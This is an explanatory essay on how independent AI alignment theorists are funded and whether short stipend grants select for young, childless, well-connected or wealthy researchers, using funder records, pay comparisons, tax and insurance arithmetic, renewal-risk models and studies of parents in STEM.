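# Who can afford to be an independent alignment theorist: how money and stage of life select researchers

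## What is an independent alignment theorist, and who pays one?

AI alignment is the problem of designing AI systems that follow their users' intentions and behave in ways that are good for people. It is hard because engineers train modern systems instead of programming their behaviour line by line, so a system can learn goals that nobody intended. An independent alignment theorist does mathematical or conceptual research on this problem without an employer. Most live on stipend grants, which cover one person's living costs for a fixed period, usually a few months to a year, and come with no employment contract or benefits. Some people in and around the field suspect that this funding favours those who are young, childless, well connected or wealthy, and that the field loses ideas and mathematical ability as a result.

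Theoretical work here means definitions, theorems and arguments about how capable systems in general would behave, rather than experiments on a particular model. One research question of this kind is whether the "natural abstraction hypothesis" holds. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021), a grant report from a group of charitable funds tied to the effective altruism movement, lists $35,000 for John Wentworth to test it.

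A box of gas holds a huge number of molecules, but its temperature, volume and quantity are enough to predict how hard it will push on a piston. In symbols, if X is the full state of a system and Y is anything far away from it, there is a short summary f(X) for which P(Y | X) ≈ P(Y | f(X)), so knowing the rest of X barely improves a prediction of Y. According to the hypothesis, most of the world has summaries like this, they include everyday human concepts such as "tree", and very different minds, including AIs, will settle on roughly the same set. If that is true, a researcher could hope to find a concept like "a person coming to harm" inside an AI system and base instructions on it. Otherwise, the system's concepts may have no counterpart in human thought, and many alignment proposals may fail.

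### Why anyone does this alone

Wentworth (2021), in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, argued for working without an employer. In a mature science, newcomers inherit a paradigm, meaning shared problems, methods and standards for a good answer. Alignment had none, he wrote, so finding the right way to pose the problem was a central part of the job. That is harder for people committed to an existing organisation's strategy. Someone with no employer can start from scratch and bring in tools the field lacks. Wentworth drew on systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory.

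He compares the situation with optics before Newton, when, according to the historian Thomas Kuhn, every writer had to rebuild the subject from its foundations. This gives theorists freedom, but without common ground they must put a lot of effort into explaining why the problem matters and why their tools might work, partly to get useful criticism and partly to get paid.

This is a first-hand account by someone for whom the arrangement worked, and the argument supports less than it first appears to. The argument is for freedom to choose a problem, which a tenured professor or a researcher at an institute with a loose enough brief can have without living from grant to grant. It is also a little dated. In 2021 Wentworth could describe alignment as largely a problem that hadn't happened yet, but much of alignment research is now experimental work on systems in daily use. His point is still strong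 only for conceptual research, which he was writing about.

Institutions also pay for theory. The Alignment Project, a grant programme run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), has £27 million from a group of partners, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and its fields include mathematics and learning theory. Its first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 of them for full applications and has announced the first 60 grantees. Independent work is therefore one of several routes, and some of the people it shuts out may be doing the same work in a university.

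### From application to renewal

Long before applying for a grant, a would-be theorist reads the existing work, picks a problem and posts some reasoning about it in public, typically on LessWrong, a forum where much of the field's informal writing appears. Nobody pays for this stage. Wentworth left a job as a data scientist in late 2018 and received his first grant in late 2019. He spent some of that year trying other things, and guessed that someone with his background and a clear goal would need only a few months.

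Wentworth spent about a day on the grant application. Managers at the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), then the main source of such grants, usually answered within about a month. They judged the plan and the applicant based on the form, a reference or the applicant's public writing. Wentworth knew some of the managers and had won several grants, so the process probably went more smoothly for him than it would for a stranger.

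The theorist then works until the term ends and the income stops. To renew the grant, the theorist generally has to apply again. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a larger funder, tells past grantees that earlier support does not mean they will get more, and that different people will probably judge the new application and may view the work differently.

### The funders at the end of 2026

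For nine years the LTFF was the obvious place to apply. It specialised in small grants, and between 2017 and August 2026 it made more than 820 of all sizes, totalling just under $35 million, an average of roughly $42,000 across all the causes it supported. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey of grant databases with figures up to the end of 2024, puts the LTFF's median AI safety grant at $25,000, compared with $100,000 at the SFF and $257,000 at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), probably the field's largest funder at the time. Open Philanthropy offered grants to individuals who wanted to move into the field, but it usually funded organisations.

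The LTFF's managers announced its closure on 11 August 2026, and the EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* page dates the launch of its successor to the same day. Caleb Parikh (2026), who headed the fund, wrote in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that it was closing because other grantmakers had entered the field since 2017 and because he and his colleagues had other work they thought more valuable.

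He also said that many of the grants he was most excited about were legally awkward for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that houses EA Funds. This matters a good deal for independents, because his first example was grants to individuals. Many of these unusual grants took disproportionate time, and he found himself adjusting what he would consider to fit what the charity could comfortably handle.

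The LTFF had about $3.7 million left. Its managers are directing about $2.8 million to existing applicants and similar projects, and about $0.9 million went to seed its successor, the Transformative AI Fund. The new fund has full-time staff, accepts applications from individuals at any time, and typically grants between $10,000 and $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page. Parikh wanted to preserve a well-known place where an individual could apply without an introduction, and the new fund's stated terms match that aim.

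EA Funds now wants to back new projects, though. It argues that the field has built fellowships and courses to develop people but has done less to start the organisations that would employ them. A theorist who needs a second year to think about definitions is not starting a new project, so the fund may not pay for that year. Its first report on its grants, promised before the end of 2026, should make this clearer.

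Most of the LTFF's remaining money was to go through Lightcone Commons, a platform that Oliver Habryka launched in the summer (Habryka 2026, *Lightcone Commons*). Habryka was an LTFF manager and runs the organisation behind LessWrong. Funders on the platform rank the evaluators whose judgement they trust, evaluators rank projects, and a formula divides the cost among the funders. If one funder would support a project up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 in proportion to their budgets and the second pays the remaining $50,000.

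Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15–25 million, much of it from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Lightcone Commons had decided its first grants by November, according to its site.

Individuals can apply, and Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* page lists only four required sections. The platform's staff work out whether a person's research counts as charitable and, if it does, provide fiscal sponsorship, an arrangement in which a charity receives and administers money for someone who has no charity of their own. They warn that they probably can't pay anyone in Russia or India. (An Indian reader suggested a research contract in place of a grant, and Habryka said he would look into it.)

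A scheme like this can leave applicants waiting months for money. Someone who missed the first deadline, 23 August, by a day could expect an answer around 23 January and the money within a month after that. Under the rules at launch, applications closed two months before each set of decisions. A theorist who began a six-month grant on 24 August would therefore have had to apply for the next one by about 23 November, halfway through the first, to be reasonably sure of avoiding a gap. When a reader complained about such delays, Habryka replied that the fixed deadline applied only to the first round, that later waits would average about two months, and that he hoped to move to monthly rounds in 2027.

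Habryka has also added a faster way to pay applicants. A funder can give a trusted person a budget to spend right away. If that person advances a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round awards to the project refills the budget. Habryka aims for most successful applicants to have at least part of their money within a week or two. If that works, the renewal problem will shrink a lot. He said such grants would be limited in the first round.

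The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has more money but is harder for an individual to use. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports that the fund's evaluators recommended $34.33 million that year, and its organisers expected $20–40 million for 2026. But it considers independent researchers only if they already have an agreement with a fiscal sponsor, and a round takes six to eight months, longer than many stipend grants last. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had served as an evaluator, wrote in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that the 2026 round had over 200 applications even after filtering, and that the process was "clearly breaking down". The fund had planned to announce its main results in September but apparently had not done so by early December.

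Manifund, the smallest of these channels, gives budgets to individual "regrantors" to spend at their own discretion. Its *Where regrantors give* page shows 331 grants from 22 regrantors to 201 projects, totaling $5.1 million, or about $15,000 per grant. In the cycle that ended in mid-2026, regrantors spent $2.0 million of a $2.1 million budget.

Austin Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz both have a lot of their wealth tied to AI. One of the people he consulted thought there was at least a 10% chance that the leading laboratories would lose most of their value within two years. Such a crash could hit several of an independent's possible funders at once, a risk that worries someone with savings less than someone without.

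### What a selection effect is

A selection effect is a difference between the people who do a kind of work and the people who could have done it, caused by who enters or who stays. If most alignment theorists are young, that alone is little evidence of a selection effect, because the people with the right mathematics and interest may be young too.

Wentworth thought the field had drawn mostly on undergraduates because they had no other career path to leave, would work for very little, and had no academic habits of salesmanship to unlearn. Only the second reason concerns money. He also thought, in 2021, that funding had improved enough for many postgraduates and adjunct professors to earn more as independents than in their current jobs. That was one grantee's impression, and nobody had measured it.

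A grant can also change the work of people already in the field. A theorist who must show results after six months may pick a problem that yields a result in five months. This effect is separate from selection, since it would remain even if funders chose grantees by lottery. Outsiders who see many quick projects can't tell from that alone whether patient people never joined the field or joined and began choosing shorter projects.

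Selection can happen when people seek their first grant or after they have started work, and a headcount can't distinguish between the two. Suppose ten parents and ten people without children each win a first grant, and each year nine in ten of the childless researchers continue but only six in ten of the parents do. After three years, about seven of the childless researchers and two of the parents would remain. A survey at that point would find few parents, even though no funder had turned one away and parents had been just as keen to apply. Longer grants or health insurance might help these parents stay, but an easier application would not.

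The suspicion about independent funding consists of four claims, each of which needs to be tested by comparison with equally able people outside the field. The first is that short grants favour young people, who have less of a career to give up. The second is that they favour people without children, who can more easily survive a gap between payments. The third is that they favour people with connections, because funders find it easier to trust applicants they know, or whose friends they know. The fourth is that they favour people with savings or family money, who can pay for the unpaid months before a first grant and between later ones.

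These claims can conflict. Savings tend to grow with age, so a system that rewarded wealth alone would favour older people. A mathematician of 55 with a paid-off house and grown-up children might find it easier to accept a six-month grant than a graduate of 25 with debts would.

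## What does a grant pay, and who can live on it?

The LTFF granted John Wentworth $35,000 in 2021, when he was 29. He wrote in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* that he expected to make about $90,000 that year, so the grant was not his full pay. The fund gave no term for the grant and Wentworth didn't itemise his income, so the $35,000 can't be converted to an annual rate. Many figures in lists of grants are like this, and a single grant may be all of a person's income or less than half of it.

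EA Funds lists another grant from the same round, $60,000 for Adam Shimi to spend a year on independent alignment research. He had a doctorate in the theory of distributed computing and was struggling to find a job at a research organisation during the pandemic. The fund was also topping up the income of an Oxford doctoral student whose stipend was £15,000, about $21,000 at the time. Adam Gleave, the manager who assessed that grant, estimated that $20,000 a year, spent on things like a cleaner and office equipment, would free the student to work two to eight more hours a week. Gleave would gladly have paid $50 for an hour of a typical junior safety researcher's time, which comes to $100,000 for a 2,000-hour year, but he leaned against paying $200.

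Between January 2022 and April 2023, the LTFF's rates for theoretical work varied widely. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of learning agents, received $100,000 for two years ($50,000 a year). Another grantee received $24,000 for three months ($96,000 a year) to work on agent foundations, the theory of what goal-directed systems are, and a third received $30,000 for six months ($60,000 a year) to work on similar questions. Someone planning to start a research group in Buenos Aires received $6,000 for six months ($12,000 a year). Local wages explain some of the spread, and some grantees may have had other income, as Wentworth apparently did.

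### The 70% rule

In 2023 the LTFF described how its managers commonly set stipends. A manager estimated what the applicant would earn for similar industry work in the place they planned to live, and took roughly 70% of that. If the applicant had asked for close to this figure, the manager approved the request. If not, the manager considered changing the amount in light of the applicant's record. The fund used this rule especially for new grantees, and it set stipends below industry pay partly to deter people who only wanted the money.

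Managers were more likely to cut a request that looked too high than to raise one that looked too low, so an applicant who didn't know the going rate could end up with less.

The fund applied the rule flexibly and evidently took family costs into account. One guest manager wrote that the amount could depend on whether an applicant had a family and how expensive their city was. Someone who could earn $300,000 elsewhere would probably get less than 70% of that, while someone who could earn only $50,000 might get all of it or more. This is one manager's account of a case-by-case practice, and it doesn't show how much extra a parent received.

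By late 2024 the LTFF put the typical cost of funding one person for a year at about $100,000. At that rate, the fund's median AI safety grant of $25,000 would fund one person for three months.

### What else a researcher could earn

In 2026, a newcomer looking for an alternative to a first stipend grant would probably consider fellowships. MATS pairs people who are new to AI safety with experienced mentors for twelve weeks. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, it offers housing, meals, travel and $6,400 a month, up from $5,000 a month for the autumn 2026 cohort. Fellows can apply to stay on for another 6 to 12 months at a higher rate. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, runs a four-month fellowship that pays $3,850 a week, or about $67,000 in total, which is more than Shimi got for a whole year in 2021.

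Permanent research jobs pay far more than grants. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose theoretical alignment research is the closest match to independent theory, advertised salaries of $150,000 to $400,000 in 2022. Anthropic, a large laboratory, offers $350,000 to $500,000 before equity in its job advert *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*.

| Position | Stated pay | Rate for a full year | What comes with it |
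|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford doctoral student, 2021 | £15,000 a year | about $21,000 | A degree |
| MATS fellow, early 2027 | $6,400 a month | $76,800 | Housing, meals, travel, office |
| MATS extension, 2027 | $7,680 a month | $92,160 | Mentor, computing budget |
| Typical LTFF stipend, 2024 | $100,000 a year | $100,000 | No benefits |
| Anthropic fellow, 2026 | $3,850 a week | about $200,000 | Mentor, workspace, some benefits |
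| ARC researcher, 2022 | $150,000–400,000 a year | $150,000–400,000 | A job in a small theory team |
| Anthropic alignment researcher, 2026 | $350,000–500,000 a year | $350,000–500,000 | Equity, benefits, parental leave |

The Anthropic fellowship lasts only four months, so the table gives its full-year rate just for comparison, but a MATS fellow who gets a 12-month extension does earn the $92,160. Under the 70% rule, a $100,000 stipend corresponds to a salary of about $143,000, which is below the bottom of ARC's range and well under half the bottom of Anthropic's. The LTFF knew that some of its grantees could earn over $400,000 at an AI laboratory, and 70% of $400,000 is $280,000. The theory grants to Kosoy and the others were far below that.

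The laboratory figure overstates what many theorists give up, though. Anthropic wants substantial software or machine learning experience, interviews candidates in Python, and describes the work as large collaborative experiments. Someone who proves theorems about idealised agents may be unable to get that job and may not want it. A grant should instead be compared with the person's outside option, the best position they would give up to take it. That could be a $400,000 laboratory job or a doctoral stipend of $21,000, and even a modest grant would be a large raise over the stipend.

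### Why a dollar of grant is worth less than a dollar of salary

The most familiar reason is tax, though it is a fairly small one. A US employee in 2026 pays 6.2% of wages up to $184,500 towards Social Security, the state pension system, plus 1.45% towards Medicare, the public health insurance for older people. The employer pays the same again, according to The Tax Adviser's *Social Security wage base and COLA announced for 2026*. A self-employed person pays both shares, a combined rate of 15.3%, but can deduct half of this tax from their income when calculating their income tax, according to the IRS's *Self-employment tax (Social Security and Medicare taxes)*.

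Under the IRS's (2025) tax brackets and deductions for 2026, a single person with a $100,000 salary keeps about $79,000 after federal taxes. The same person with a $100,000 grant, taxed as self-employment income, keeps about $74,000. This $5,000 annual difference is somewhat smaller if the grantee qualifies for a separate deduction for business income.

Health insurance can cost a family much more than that. Family cover through an employer costs an average of $28,303 in 2026, of which workers pay only $7,471, according to *Private Insurance* by KFF, an American health policy research organisation. Suppose one parent earns $100,000 and the other has no income. After federal taxes and premiums, but before any credits for children, the household has about $79,000 left if the earner is an employee with average family cover. It has about $54,000 left if the earner is a grantee who has to buy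 a policy at the full average price.

That $25,000 gap is close to a worst case. KFF reports that Americans who buy their own insurance can get subsidies, but that for a single person these stop at an income of $62,600 in 2026. A single grantee on $100,000 therefore pays full price. The cut-off rises with household size and is well above $100,000 for a family of four, so a family that size would get a subsidy that closes much of the gap, though the policy might still be worse than an employer's.

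A grantee also has no employer paying into a pension. An American grantee whose money runs out generally can't claim the unemployment insurance available to employees who lose a job. Anthropic offers its staff parental leave, but a grantee who has a baby in month four of a six-month grant has to hope the funder will be flexible. The LTFF acknowledged in 2023 that its stipends came without health insurance, an office or administrative support, and often gave less security than a job.

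One American grantee found a dollar of grant money clearly worse than a dollar of salary, even before counting employer benefits, and paid separately for disability insurance, a retirement account and a health plan. The arrangement still worked, partly because the grantee kept the old job until a one-year grant was final and every renewal came through well before the previous grant ended.

After tax, these sums can be very different outside the United States. MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions* tells fellows to treat their stipends as private grants and follow the tax rules of the country where they live. In some countries, that can mean paying no tax. A tax lawyer in Brazil advised an LTFF grantee that the grant was exempt because it was for research and didn't buy a service for the funder. Sweden can also exempt stipends if the funder pays them in a lump sum rather than monthly. Australia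 exempts some scholarships, but not if the recipient has to work in return.

A tax-free grant of $68,000 leaves a grantee with as much money as a taxed grant of about $90,000 would leave a single person in the US, and in a country with public health care the grantee may not need to buy health insurance. A fund that matches stipends to local gross salaries can therefore leave two equally paid grantees with very different amounts to live on. Grantees who pay no tax still risk a gap between grants.

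### Two people with the same grant

Two hypothetical theorists each have $30,000 in savings and receive a 12-month grant worth $68,000 after tax. One lives alone and spends $3,000 a month. The other spends $7,500 a month, including health insurance, and supports two children and a partner who has no income.

After a year, the single theorist has spent $36,000 and has $62,000 left. Their runway, the time they can cover living costs with no income, is between 20 and 21 months. The parent has spent $90,000 and has $8,000 left, enough for about one month.

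A single person keeps about $74,000 of a $100,000 grant after federal tax, so the $68,000 figure is about right only for a single person who pays another $6,000 in state or city tax. A married couple with one income keeps about $79,000, because their standard deduction is twice as large and their tax brackets are wider. Credits for two children raise that to roughly $83,000. If both theorists receive $100,000 and live somewhere without a state income tax, the single one ends the year with nearly 23 months of runway and the parent with about three.

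Family tax relief therefore does little to help the parent survive a gap between grants, but it makes a bigger difference to how long the family could last without a gap. Without the relief, the parent has $68,000 a year after tax and falls short by about $1,800 a month, so the savings run out after 16 months even if every grant is renewed on time. With it, the parent has $83,000, the shortfall is under $600 a month, and the same savings last more than four years. The parent would need a grant of about $109,000 to break even.

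Savings also have to cover the time before the first grant. If preparing takes three unpaid months, the single theorist begins the grant with $21,000 and has enough money. The parent begins it with $7,500. If the $68,000 arrives in monthly payments, the family runs out of savings in the fifth month of the grant. If it all arrives on the first day, the money lasts into the eleventh month.

These results all depend on the spending figures. If the family could live on $5,000 a month, it would end the year with more than seven months of runway. A partner with a salary and health insurance would probably help more than any tax rule.

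### "Prefers not to" and "cannot"

Whether someone takes a grant depends on two conditions, and a person can meet one and fail the other. Let y be a year's income from the grant after tax, and w the after-tax value of the outside option, including benefits. Let v be the income the person would give up each year for the sake of doing this work. The person wants the grant if

y + v > w.

Now let S be the person's savings when the grant begins, T its length in months, m the monthly income from it after tax, c monthly spending beyond what a partner's earnings cover, and g the number of months without income before the next grant. The person can afford the grant if

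S + T(m − c) − gc > 0,

and if savings stay above zero at every point along the way. Someone who can borrow can add that credit to S.

Suppose both theorists could have a job that pays $120,000 a year after tax, and each would give up $60,000 a year to do alignment theory. The grant is worth $68,000 + $60,000 = $128,000 to each of them, so both prefer it to the job. If a three-month gap follows the grant, the single theorist still has $53,000 at the end of it, but the parent is $14,500 short. The parent faces a liquidity constraint, a lack of cash or credit that stops someone from choosing what they would otherwise prefer.

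A laboratory researcher with $500,000 in savings, a job worth $250,000 after tax, and the same willingness to give up $60,000 could afford years of gaps but would still prefer the job. The two refusals may look identical to a funder. But a bridging loan of $14,500 would get the parent through the gap, while the laboratory researcher wouldn't leave the job unless the grant rose by more than $122,000 after tax.

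"Cannot" and "will not" are harder to separate in practice than in the algebra. The parent could perhaps move somewhere cheaper or cut spending, so "cannot" partly means "will not do that to the children". People also don't know in advance how long a gap will last, and someone who could manage three months may sensibly decline a grant because the gap might last nine. If a survey asked people why they had turned down a grant, both the parent and the laboratory researcher might answer, "I couldn't afford it".

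EA Funds recognises the second condition in its plans for the LTFF's successor. It wants to answer applicants quickly because those who can't get money in time may have to choose a doctorate or a secure job instead. Faster answers shorten g, but they don't help a family whose spending exceeds its grant every month.

### How renewal risk adds up

A theorist who wants to make a career of grant-funded work risks a gap in funding at every renewal. If each renewal has an 80% chance of success and the outcomes are independent, the chance of getting three in a row is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. The length of the grant matters a great deal, because shorter grants require more renewals for the same amount of work.

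| Length of each grant | Renewals needed for four years | Chance of four unbroken years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1 | 80% |
| 1 year | 3 | 51% |
| 6 months | 7 | 21% |
| 3 months | 15 | 4% |

The 80% is an assumption, and real figures are hard to find. More than 80% of the MATS fellows who apply for an extension get one, but that figure covers a single extension within a programme whose staff already know them, and it leaves out fellows who didn't apply. Fellows no longer need outside money for an extension, as they did until recently, which makes one of the riskiest moments for a new researcher easier.

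The independent researcher whose grants were all renewed argued that winning one grant is strong evidence of being able to win the next, because by then the person has another year of experience and better contacts. A grantmaker replied that a first grant is weaker evidence, because a funder may pay for someone to try the work even if there is only a 20% chance that they will turn out to be outstanding. Most people funded on those odds should expect not to be outstanding.

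Grantees also differ in their chances of renewal, and a newcomer doesn't know whether theirs are high or low. If half of grantees have a 95% chance at each renewal and the other half have a 65% chance, the average at the first renewal is still 80%, but 86% of the first group and 27% of the second will get through three renewals.

Grantees can also lose funding for reasons unrelated to their work. At the end of 2022 the LTFF had less money to spend and raised its bar for grants. By its own ratings, 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year would have missed the new bar. If renewal applications were like the rest, more than a quarter of grantees could have done work as good as before and still lost their income. In mid-2023 the fund put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that cleared the bar. One person who had applied in April reported sending two emails over the next four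 months and hearing nothing, and a manager later apologised. In August 2026 the LTFF announced that it was closing.

Runway matters most after a failed renewal, which doesn't have to end a career. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* expects Lightcone Commons to hold a round roughly every three months. With 20 months of runway, the single theorist could enter six more rounds after a rejection. If each application independently had a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is 88%. The true figure is probably lower, because evaluators who have rejected an applicant once may do so again. The parent, with one month of runway, would have to find another job before the next round was decided.

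## Do short grants favour the young and those without children?

In *Grantees*, Wagner (2022) asked the EA Forum, where many of the field's funders and grantees write, whether someone in mid-career who wanted a stable home for a family could live on grants. A friend had suggested applying for one, which he found tempting but "somewhat insane". He thought graduates just out of university might be happy with a one-year grant. He would have liked advice from a grantee with children, but couldn't guess what it would be.

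At least two of the people who answered had children. Ulrik Horn had two children and had always worked as a full-time employee. Living on a grant frightened him until he decided the fear was irrational. Recruiters often wrote to him, and former employers had asked him to come back. He was more than 90% confident he could find a full-time job within a week or two of a grant running out, though he acknowledged that many people couldn't.

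Steven Byrnes, the American grantee who kept his old job until his first one-year grant was final, also had children. He argued that almost nobody except tenured professors has real job security, and that a grantee who loses funding can go back to the kind of job they had before. Linch, a fund manager, agreed that most independent researchers could find decent work elsewhere, but urged grantees not to assume that three-month or one-year grants were as secure as normal jobs unless the funder had explicitly said so.

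Ben Williamson received three grants for a project outside AI early in his career. He thought the skills he gained could make up for the insecurity, but admitted this was easier to say with few responsibilities to anyone but himself.

Horn and Byrnes both relied on being easy to employ. Good job prospects make a grant less attractive, but they also shorten the gap in income if the grant isn't renewed. The parent with one month of runway could get through a two-week job search like Horn's, but not a three-month one. So short grants may be harder on parents whose skills won't get them a job quickly than on parents in general. A theorist is more likely to be in that position than a consultant.

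We can't tell from the thread how many parents manage it, because most people who answer a question about how grantees live are still grantees, and Horn had only considered becoming one.

In *ryancarey's shortform*, Ryan Carey argued that people value job security more as they get older, as he had noticed in himself, and that anyone trying to raise children would value it even more. He wrote that grants to individuals, even highly capable ones, normally lasted about twelve months. He suspected that grantmakers overlook the problem because they generally have permanent jobs themselves.

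### One who stayed and one who left

Byrnes is good evidence that a parent can last in alignment research. He has a doctorate in physics from Berkeley and worked as a physicist in universities and industry, according to Foresight Institute's *Steven Byrnes*. When he announced his first full-time year of safety research, he said he had previously done it in spare moments "between work and kids". The money for that year came through Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, and a donor lottery, in which donors pool their money and a random draw picks the one who decides where it all goes. Byrnes was still publishing in August 2026 as a research fellow at the Astera Institute, a science non-profit, so he presumably no longer has to look for funding every year.

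He had a public record of research before he gave up his salary, so his family didn't have to live on savings while he learned the field. He learned it in his spare time, and a childless graduate could probably have done so faster. Early grant renewals also prevented gaps in his income.

In *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020), Richard Möhn described four years of trying and failing to become an alignment researcher. He started in 2016 as a research student at Kagoshima University in Japan, and from 2017 he supported himself with part-time work. He left that job around the end of 2018, when Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI systems on human feedback, began to fund him.

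Christiano's money covered nine months between January 2019 and January 2020. Möhn had settled on $5,000 a month, which he said sounds like a lot to a student but is not much compared with a programmer's pay. It had to cover his social insurance, the time he spent on accounts and taxes, and savings for periods without income. Much of his work was programming to test alignment proposals, so he was only partly a theorist.

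He then applied to the LTFF and the similar EA Foundation Fund, and both rejected him. He knew of no other promising funder and no alignment organisation that would hire him to work remotely. A research camp in Toronto had admitted him and chosen his proposal for one of its teams, but he couldn't afford to support himself from March to May. In March 2020 he announced that he was leaving the field and would look for work in software.

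Möhn didn't want to leave Kagoshima, for unspecified family reasons. The city is far from where alignment researchers gather, so he didn't routinely meet them, and he thought he had failed to build relationships with people who could have persuaded the fund managers. Travel might have helped, but he missed the best events and felt he had neither the time nor the money for the others. His family ties put him at a disadvantage by keeping him in Kagoshima, and a bigger monthly stipend would have only partly solved that.

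They may not have decided the outcome, though. Möhn put a lot of weight on having no degree beyond a bachelor's in computer science, knowing too little mathematics and machine learning, and having wasted time. He thought his biggest mistake was chasing results and jobs from the start instead of spending 2016 to 2018 studying the basics. An applicant with the same record who was single and free to live anywhere might have received the same two rejections.

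Möhn did give up one route back to alignment for financial reasons. He considered spending three months improving his machine learning skills, finding an engineering job in that area, and returning to alignment later. But the pandemic had begun and he disliked income risk, so he took a software job as soon as he could. He stayed somewhat involved in the field, and that winter he coordinated applications for a later camp.

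One reader who replied to Möhn had given up a doctorate in 2011, partly because a sick spouse couldn't work and the couple needed more money. By 2017 the reader had a programming career and was doing unpaid alignment research alongside it. This researcher avoided the problem of short grants by never depending on one, so a count of grantees would leave them out.

### Why the field is young

A 2024 survey by AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, suggests that most alignment researchers are under 30. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* covers about 125 alignment researchers and about 250 people from the wider effective altruism movement. Most of the effective altruism group were over 30, and 65% of them had been involved for two years or more, compared with about 40% of the alignment researchers.

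AE Studio found its respondents mainly by posting on LessWrong and the EA Forum. They worked at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, at universities and in training programmes, and 18% were helping to lead an organisation. The result therefore describes the whole field, including many salaried people, and is weak evidence about independent theorists.

One explanation is that the field is new. If nobody ever left, a field in which 40% of people had at least two years' experience would be growing by about 58% a year (since 1/1.58² ≈ 0.40), and half its members would have arrived in the past 18 months. That explains why careers in the field are short, but not why the people are young, since the newcomers could just as well be 45. Something must make younger people more likely to move into the field.

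Wentworth's reasons included undergraduates' willingness to work for very little, but *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* also describes a cost. A lot of alignment research benefits from a broad technical background, which takes years to build, so by recruiting the young the field had ended up with fewer broadly trained researchers than it needed. (Whether mathematicians do their best work young is a separate question.)

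Wentworth hoped to recruit somewhat older people. Some students who had read LessWrong's founding essays about ten years earlier would by then be postgraduates or adjunct professors with strong technical skills and a rough idea of the alignment problem. Three years later, most of AE Studio's respondents were still under 30, so if these people did come, they were too few to make most of the field 30 or older.

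Fellowships, the usual way into the field, may favour people who are young and have no children. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent*, a 2026 forum post, argues that they suit people at the start of their careers. Someone established has to quit a job and take a large pay cut for a programme of about three months, with no promise of a stable job afterwards. MATS offers its fellows free housing, which helps a single person a lot, but a fellow with a family probably still has to pay the rent at home.

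According to the post, mid-career people could learn enough about AI safety from about a week of reading and a weekend workshop. Its author mostly has managers, communicators and operations staff in mind. A theorist needs much longer, and so would still face the expensive part of the move. One commenter liked the idea that a difficult entry selects for commitment, but conceded that family duties would stop some committed people.

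Paid programmes for senior people have started to appear. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists the Anthropic Residency (a research placement of six weeks to six months for established technical leaders) and M3 (a fellowship for senior security professionals). Neither seems aimed at theorists, and the residency is as short as many stipend grants.

Recruiting could make the field young even if every grant lasted five years. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how the field built its own system in which "eager young researchers" can train, find funding and publish. An organisation that looks for talent in student groups and beginners' programmes will mostly find students. A 45-year-old mathematician may never consider whether they could live on a grant, because nobody has tried to recruit them.

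Older applicants may also face bias. In a discussion of *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles (FBB #5)* (gergo, 2025), one commenter said they had often seen young people in effective altruism assume that older people were closed-minded and hard to work with. Another, who had just turned 50, said they had found people receptive. Both could well be right about the people they had met.

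Gergo has a different explanation. He thinks employers turn down some skilled, experienced applicants early on because the applicants lack "context", roughly a familiarity with the field and how people in it think. Getting that familiarity takes time, and a parent with a full-time job has little to spare. Rejecting people for this reason would affect the field's age much as prejudice against older applicants would, even if employers had no such prejudice.

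Comparing grantees with salaried alignment researchers would help. If both groups are equally young, short grants are probably not the main reason grantees are young, although many of the salaried researchers may have started out on grants. AE Studio asked people about their roles and released its anonymised data, so someone could attempt this comparison. But splitting 125 people by age and role would leave very small groups.

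### What happens when scientists have children

The best evidence about children comes from people with salaries. The sociologists Erin Cech and Mary Blair-Loy (2019) used US government survey data on professionals in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) who had full-time jobs in 2003. According to Inside Higher Ed, they compared 841 who had a first child early in the study with 3,365 who still had no children in 2010.

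UC San Diego's *The Price of Parenting in STEM* reports that 43% of new mothers and 23% of new fathers had left full-time STEM work within four to seven years of their child's birth or adoption. Some would have left anyway, so these figures overstate the effect of having a child. But new parents left more often than similar people without children, and were more likely to give family reasons for leaving. Few of those who left had returned by the time their children reached school age.

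Mothers and fathers left full-time STEM work in different ways. Stanford's *How to Keep Parents From Fleeing STEM Careers* reports that 15% of the new mothers stopped working for at least a while and 11% went part-time within STEM. Among the new fathers, 3% stopped working and 2% went part-time, and most of those who left took full-time jobs in other fields. These fathers may have been looking for better or steadier pay, or they may have wanted shorter hours or a shorter commute.

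AE Studio's alignment researchers were almost nine to one male. If new parents left at the rates Cech and Blair-Loy found, a group with that mix would lose about 25% of them within four to seven years. Grantees might leave faster, since they have no paid leave and no job to return to. But they can choose their own hours and work at home, which many parents would want.

These results also weaken the case for blaming grants. If technical workers often leave after a first child even when they have ordinary jobs, a shortage of parents among independent theorists wouldn't show that grants had driven them out. Showing that would require evidence that grantees leave at a higher rate than comparable employees.

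Parents who stay in research don't clearly produce less. Ruberto, Alesci and colleagues (2026), in *Parenthood and care in academia*, combined earlier studies in five small meta-analyses and found average effects on productivity indistinguishable from zero, although results varied widely across studies. In their own survey, parenthood had no robust link with publications or with performance on a standard task once they adjusted for people's jobs and care duties. Adjusting for care duties may hide part of the effect, because having a child would slow a researcher down mainly through the time spent looking after it.

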